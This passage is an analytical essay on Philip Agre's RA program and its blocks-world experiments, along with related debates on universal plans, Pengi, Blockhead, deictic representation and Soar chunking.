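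Agre compares two extreme ways of pursuing a goal. An agent can break the goal down completely into elementary actions before it starts. Or it can choose only the first subgoal, break that down in the same way, and act before it has decided on the second subgoal. If nothing unexpected happens, both agents perform the same actions. Orderly behaviour is therefore no evidence that an agent has a complete Plan.

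When people decide each step only as they reach it, an early choice can cause trouble later. Agre answers that people learn from experience. When he made tea while working in some friends' laboratory, he would get out a cup and a tea bag before putting the kettle on, and then had to wait for the water to boil. After a few rounds he realised that he could start the kettle first. Soon afterwards he began switching on the electric stove before filling the kettle. Learning this way works if the person makes tea often and a bad order wastes only a few minutes. Agre accepts that there is a strong case for detailed advance planning in a world that is both unforgiving and predictable, but calls this "an odd combination found only in board games". That seems too narrow, since some practical tasks also allow only one attempt.

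RA's goal hierarchy is also more conventional than Agre's theory. If every goal serves a larger one, there must be a First Goal at the top that nothing explains. Agre contrasts this with his "metabolic" view, in which activity consists of overlapping cycles. A household might buy milk every couple of days, buy coffee every couple of weeks, and wash the same dishes every day. He thought a better theory of motivation would have to include such cycles, but he had not worked one out, so he used ordinary goals and subgoals in RA.

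The idea of running arguments explains only settled routine, not the causes or effects of new thoughts. When Agre writes about making breakfast, he means making it once repetition has made it routine. AI researchers tended to assume that such behaviour must be the mechanical execution of a stored Plan. Agre disagrees because the circuit responds to the kitchen as it is at each moment, even when none of the reasoning is new.

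### Would the circuit be too large?

Replacing planning with a circuit raises the question of how large the circuit must be. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg criticised several proposals to store an agent's responses in advance. He defined a universal plan as a function that assigns an immediately executable action to every possible situation. He did not discuss RA, but he classed Agre and Chapman's later game-playing program, Pengi, as an approximate universal plan, meaning one that sometimes gives a poor answer.

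In his main argument, he compares the number of possible universal plans with the number of possible circuits. Suppose an agent has *n* sensors that each read yes or no, and *a* actions that it can take in any combination. There are 2^n possible situations, which is more than a billion for thirty sensors, and (2^a)^(2^n) ways to assign actions to them, each of which is a universal plan. A circuit of *g* two-input gates can take at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) forms, because there are sixteen types of gate, and each gate input and each action can be connected to any of g + n signals. For circuits of *g* gates to represent every universal plan, *g* must grow exponentially with *n*.

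Ginsberg illustrates the problem with an agent that must stack nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". A universal plan for this task must cover at least 362,880 situations. He accepts approximate universal plans for fast, simple activities such as video games, but thinks they are too inflexible for tasks where an agent could do better by thinking longer.

Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the count applies to arbitrary functions. The same reasoning would make vision impossible, because an image contains many pixels. Real tasks have structure that a much smaller circuit can exploit. Pengi also keeps some information in its visual system from one moment to the next, so its actions depend on more than its current sensor readings.

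To demonstrate the point, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program with a central circuit of 152 gates. It solved a version of the fruitcake problem with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10^56 ways. Blockhead copies a stack from the bottom up. It keeps track of a few places in the scene with visual markers, which work like fingers on a page. When it needs a block with a certain letter, it finds one, moves whatever is on top of it to the table, and adds the block to the copy. It never represents the full arrangement, so most differences between situations have no effect on it.

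Blockhead is a good answer to the claim that the fruitcake problem requires an enormous circuit. It is weaker evidence about activity in general, because Chapman wrote it in a day for a problem he called trivial, and its visual system read the simulation's data directly instead of analysing an image. Chapman also conceded that Pengi did not improve with practice and could not handle some kinds of new situation.

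Ginsberg's count does not apply to RA, because RA's network contains gates only for rule applications that have occurred, and each gate stores one piece of reasoning that many situations can share. Ginsberg himself allowed that it might be practical for an agent to prepare for all reasonably likely contingencies. Not much of Chapman's defence applies to RA, however, because its propositions name individual blocks, which Blockhead avoids doing. With 45 blocks, a single rule about one block resting on another could need 1,980 gates, one for each ordered pair, though that is still far from exponential growth.

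RA fires more rules when it encounters something new, so it is not limited to its stored responses. Ginsberg separately objected that, in designs that combine stored responses with fresh planning, the main work is probably deciding what to do when no stored response applies. In Agre's theory, the unexplained source does that work.

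## The blocks-world experiments and their place in Agre's critique

Agre tested RA in a blocks world because planning researchers had long used such worlds and because the simulation was easy to write. He reports seven demonstrations in the thesis. He mainly wanted to know how much of its stored reasoning from one task RA could reuse in another.

### The simulated world and the measurements

The world is a flat side view of a table, a hand and four blocks lettered A to D. In each cycle the hand can move one unit horizontally, one unit vertically, or both. It can grasp a block when its lower edge touches the block's top, and RA must repeat the grasp command every cycle to keep holding it. Unsupported blocks fall, but nothing has momentum and blocks never rotate. Under what Agre calls "velcro physics", a block stays on top of another as long as they touch, however far it overhangs.

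On every cycle Agre recorded how many rules fired, which measures new reasoning, and how many nodes in the dependency network changed between IN and OUT, which measures old and new reasoning together. He warns that only the rough size of the numbers matters. For RA to act at the speed he wanted, rule firings had to fall to near his target of five per cycle.

### The first task and its repetition

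In the first demonstration, Agre asked RA to put B on C. The hand started above B and slightly to its right. On the first cycle 229 rules fired, breaking the task into subgoals and producing decisions to move left and down. Eight rules fired on the second cycle and none on the next three, while the hand continued downward. Nothing relevant had changed, so the existing gates produced the same decision each time.

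When the hand touched B, 89 rules fired before RA grasped it, and on the next cycle 116 fired to start B moving towards C. RA had little foresight and ran B into the side of C. Another 124 rules then fired, producing an objection to moving left because the hand should not push the block it is trying to reach. There was no objection to moving up, so B slid up the side of C until it cleared the top. The objection to moving left then went OUT, and B moved left onto C. On the last cycle, 38 rules fired and 287 nodes changed state as the reasons for pursuing the task went OUT.

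These cycles account for 604 rule firings in a run of at most eighteen cycles, an average of more than 33 per cycle.

The second demonstration repeated the task from the same starting positions. One rule fired on the first cycle, because the sudden return of the blocks to their places had upset RA's information about its own movements. No rules fired after that. RA made the same moves as before, including the collision with C, and the network changed in much the same pattern. Agre writes that "it is just doing the same dumb thing much more efficiently". He reports that the hand no longer hesitated at important transitions, but gives no running times.

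### What carried over to other tasks

For the third demonstration, Agre returned RA to its state at the end of the first task, reset the blocks, and asked it to put B on D. On the first cycle, 34 rules fired. Grasping B took one rule instead of 89, because the reasons for grasping B do not depend on where it is going. RA needed 85 rules to start moving B to the right, compared with 116 to start moving it left, and 29 to finish. In total, at least 149 rules fired in seventeen cycles, or nearly nine per cycle. Agre found it hard to say how much of the reasoning about moving left ought to apply to moving right.

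The fourth demonstration gives a clearer result. Agre again started from the end of the first task and put everything back in its original position, but renamed the blocks E, F, G and H. Putting F on G was then the same as the original task except for the names.

| Event | Rules fired, B on C | Rules fired, F on G | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 229 | 159 | 69% |
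| Grasping the block | 89 | 45 | 51% |
| Starting to move it | 116 | 64 | 55% |
| Hitting the obstacle | 124 | 96 | 77% |

Over these four events RA needed 364 rule firings instead of 558, or about 65 per cent as many. It could reuse its general reasoning about goals and arguments and its responses to signals that the hand was moving or holding something, but it could not reuse anything that mentioned a particular block.

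The fifth demonstration exposed a gap in the rules. RA had just put B on C, and Agre asked it to put C on B without resetting anything. The hand moved around B, pushed it to the left and took hold of C. B was higher than C, so RA moved C upward, and it also moved C left to centre it on B. But the blocks moved together, so both arguments still applied on every later cycle. The hand and the blocks floated off the screen with what Agre calls "the nonchalant quality of a balloon taking off". The network had stored the bad reasoning just as it stored good reasoning, so RA made this mistake without hesitation.

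### The tower that fell

In the sixth demonstration, RA had to put D on C and then A on B. It stacked D on C without trouble, but the hand then had to get around that stack to reach A. 250 rules fired as RA rejected moving straight down and went left instead. One cycle later the stack was no longer in the way, so RA moved the hand down, while a separate rule proposed moving right to centre it over A. No rule objected to doing both, and the hand knocked D off C.

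The first part of the task was unfinished again. The reasons for pursuing the second part went OUT, and the reasons for the first came back IN. This changed 582 nodes but took only 61 rule firings. The hand followed D as it fell, grasped it and put it back on C. No rules fired during the last five cycles of that trip. RA then went around the stack on the other side, reached A and put it on B, finishing on the sixty-eighth cycle.

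This recovery is the best evidence in the series for deciding afresh at every moment. RA needed no separate check for failure, because its reasons for working on the second part included D being on C. But RA had also caused the accident, by accepting two proposals without checking their combined effect. Agre admits that most blocks-world planners would not make this mistake, and adds that it could not happen in most blocks worlds, which were even less realistic than his.

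The seventh demonstration repeated the same task, and RA went through exactly the same actions, including knocking D off and retrieving it. A couple of rules fired at the start, and a few stray ones fired later without affecting what RA did. Agre traces the stray firings to the way RA updated its perceptual inputs. Some inputs briefly had new values while others still had old ones, and rules fired in response to the inconsistency.

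### Three failures

Agre concluded that dependency maintenance was a success "as a narrow technical matter", but he identified three problems.

RA's most serious problem was the lack of transfer between differently named objects. Since the network's gates hold no variables, a rule about grasping whatever is under the hand must fire once for block B and again for block F. A rule about one block bumping into another may have to fire for every pair, so the network can grow with the square of the number of blocks. RA also treated left and right as separate individuals, and reasoning about one did not carry over to the other. Agre thought RA might be at its worst on an assembly line, where it would build new circuits for each item and never use them again. Everyday life presents the same difficulty, since a person may turn a thousand pages or pass a thousand cars whose identities don't affect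 what the person should do.

RA also became faster without changing its behaviour. Agre had expected stored reasoning to improve a routine by making useful conclusions available earlier, as when he learned to put the kettle on first. He attributes the lack of change partly to RA's complete knowledge of its world, which left it little to discover, and also mentions its lack of statistical learning. But the rule system seems enough to explain the result. RA fires every applicable rule as soon as its conditions hold, unlike a person, who might make tea several times before noticing a better order. The network only reproduces what the rules have already concluded.

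The remaining problem was arbitrary choice. The rules were easy to write when RA had a reason to do one of two tasks first, but when the order made no difference, Life had no way to pick one, because every rule fires on every object that matches it. Agre tried rules with arbitrary criteria, but no single criterion covered all cases, and he needed more rules to settle conflicts among them. In the end he changed the meaning of "and" in a task, so that RA should achieve the two goals in the order given instead of whatever order it chose.

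### Agre's diagnosis

Agre attributes all three problems to one mistake. On every cycle, RA received a complete description of its world as a list of propositions such as "B is on A" and "the hand is above the table". Every object in the list had a fixed name, and Agre asks, "What perceptual system knows what the objects it senses are called?"

Agre argues that naming the blocks made planning itself harder. Once a program has distinguished block B from block F, it needs extra machinery, such as variables and pattern matching, to discover that the difference does not matter. Planning researchers could object that names were a harmless simplification and that perception was a problem for other researchers, but this would not address the difficulty that names added to planning.

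He then argues that the practice had never seemed odd largely because of the blocks world itself. Children's blocks often have letters on them, and diagrams in the planning literature print each block's name inside its outline, as if a program could read it. A researcher would type a command to put B on C, where a person might point and say "put this block on that block". The blocks also look alike, so a block's appearance doesn't show what it is for, whereas a spatula looks suited to flipping pancakes. Without such cues, a program has little choice but to rely on arbitrary names.

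Agre made the experiments part of his critique of AI. He argues that researchers tend to choose test domains that suit their technology, usually without bad faith, and that people stop noticing the assumptions behind a domain once it enters the textbooks. He advises researchers to ask how a domain differs from ordinary activity, and to try the activity themselves and compare it with the task the program receives. In the book's chapter *Pengi* (1997), he makes the broader point that a field will treat every sign of trouble as a technical difficulty until it recognises its underlying metaphors. A researcher who treated RA's trouble this way would have added variables to the network and kept the names.

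### Deictic representation and Pengi

Agre's remedy was deictic representation, which represents things by their relation to the agent and its current activity. An agent using it keeps track of the-cup-I-am-drinking-from, and may register that this cup is empty, without having a symbol for cup 37. These long names are only labels for the theorist. The agent needs to be able to keep its connection to the right cup, for instance by always putting it back in the same place.

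If the network stores a reason for refilling the-cup-I-am-drinking-from, that reason applies to any cup in that role. Agre calls this passive abstraction, because the agent never has to form a generalisation. In the fourth demonstration, blocks B and F would both have been represented as the-block-I-am-holding, and the same gates could have served for both. An agent that attends to only a few things at once can also easily make arbitrary choices, by taking whatever it sees first.

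Deictic representation can fail when one object has two roles. Agre once used his coffee mug as a paperweight, then picked it up to drink, and his newspaper began to blow away. He had treated the mug as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from without connecting it to the thing holding down his paper. The scheme also leaves the designer to decide which roles an agent should recognise.

Agre and Chapman (1987) used the idea in *Pengi*, a program that plays a video game without an explicit model of the world. The player controls a penguin that kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them, while the bees try to sting the penguin or kick ice cubes back. Pengi's visual system keeps a marker on the-bee-I-am-attacking rather than naming each bee, and the same circuitry works whichever bee that is.

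Pengi's best trick is to kick one ice cube against another so that the first stops in line with a bee, then go behind it and kick it again. Pengi makes the second kick because the cube is now lined up with the bee, not because it has stored the sequence as a plan. It would do the same if the cube had got there some other way. According to Agre, Pengi played slightly better than he did and occasionally won.

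### Chunking as an alternative

Soar, the problem-solving program that Agre compared with his scheme of proposals and objections, already had another way to reuse reasoning. When Soar solves a problem by searching, a mechanism called chunking creates a new rule whose conditions are the facts the solution depended on and whose conclusion is the result. Chunks contain variables, so what Soar learns about one object can apply to another. Agre reports that in one case this let Soar exploit the symmetries of a problem and avoid an exponential search.

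Agre notes that a chunk leaves out the intermediate steps, so a new fact that should have overturned one of them may go unnoticed. He adds that chunks can have many conditions, and so take a lot of computation to match. RA doesn't need to skip steps, because its gates work in parallel and each adds only a tiny delay.

The comparison weakens Agre's diagnosis because it suggests that the transfer failure came from combining names with a circuit that could not hold variables, not from names alone. Agre's rule of supposing no more machinery than necessary gave him a reason to keep the circuit simple, but a researcher who doesn't share that preference could keep the names and accept the extra computation that matching requires. Soar's developers also found ways to reduce its dependence on a complete description. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*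 (2025) describes a Soar agent that computes a spatial relation between two objects only when it queries that relation, although it still represents the objects individually.

### How far the experiments support the diagnosis

Only the names had changed in the fourth demonstration, so they must account for the extra rule firings. Agre's wider conclusions have less support. He ran RA in a single domain with rules he had written himself, and the counts depend partly on how he wrote them. He ran no other system on the same tasks, so his comparison with Soar rests on argument rather than experiment. He also concedes that a blocks world can hardly show whether everyday activity is mostly routine, and says he had "posited" that it is.

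Pengi also did not test whether deictic representation would have fixed the problems in RA. Agre and Chapman designed Pengi's circuitry by hand and did not try to model learning, so it had no growing network in which reasoning could transfer. Agre only conjectures that deictic representation would explain most transfer. Blockhead, the program Chapman used to answer Ginsberg, came closest to returning to RA's domain, but Chapman built its circuit by hand too.

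Finney, Gardiol and Oates (2013), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, tested deictic representation in a program that learned by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The program had to remove anything on top of a green block and then pick the block up. One version received the name, colour and position of every block. Two deictic versions saw the scene through markers, much as Pengi did. The researchers expected the deictic versions to learn more easily, both for Agre's reasons and because extra objects should not make the problem larger. In the simpler of two block arrangements, the deictic versions had 512 and 4,096 possible observations, compared with about 10 billion for the version that received every block's details.

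The deictic versions nevertheless learned less well, and adding a block made their results worse. A program that receives only part of the scene must store what it has just observed, and a random exploratory move could shift its focus and make it lose track of where it was in the task. When Finney and colleagues changed the grasping action so that it always took the top block of a stack, the deictic versions learned as fast as the version with names in one arrangement and slightly faster in the other. Still, no version generally learned the best strategy.

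This shows a difficulty that was not visible in RA because RA had a complete world model. An agent that represents only what matters to its current activity needs reliable ways to find and follow those things, and Agre does not explain how it would learn them. The difficulty does not refute his theory, because the theory concerns the reuse of recorded reasons rather than learning by trial and error.

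### Later assessments

The broader dispute continued into the 1990s, when Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, contested the claim that symbolic models cannot account for rapid interaction with a changing world. RA is weak evidence for that claim because it was a symbolic rule system, and its circuit only reproduced conclusions derived from the rules.

In his retrospective essay, Agre extended his criticism of RA to Pengi. Both programs viewed their worlds from outside, as if from infinitely far away, which makes a complete description seem natural. Pengi had a more realistic visual system, but it had no body and no real location, so anything on the screen might matter at any time. It could keep track of a bee only by following it continuously, a limitation Agre compared to RA's dependence on names. He concluded that Pengi was not the clear alternative he and Chapman had hoped for.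 He considered neither program a failure and thought some of their technical methods might last.

In *Making AI Philosophical Again* (2014), which he reposted online in December 2025, Masís sees Agre's lasting contribution less as a workable AI based on Heidegger's philosophy than as pressing technical researchers to examine their own history and assumptions. That assessment fits RA, because the result that most influenced Agre himself was discovering what the letters on the blocks had concealed.
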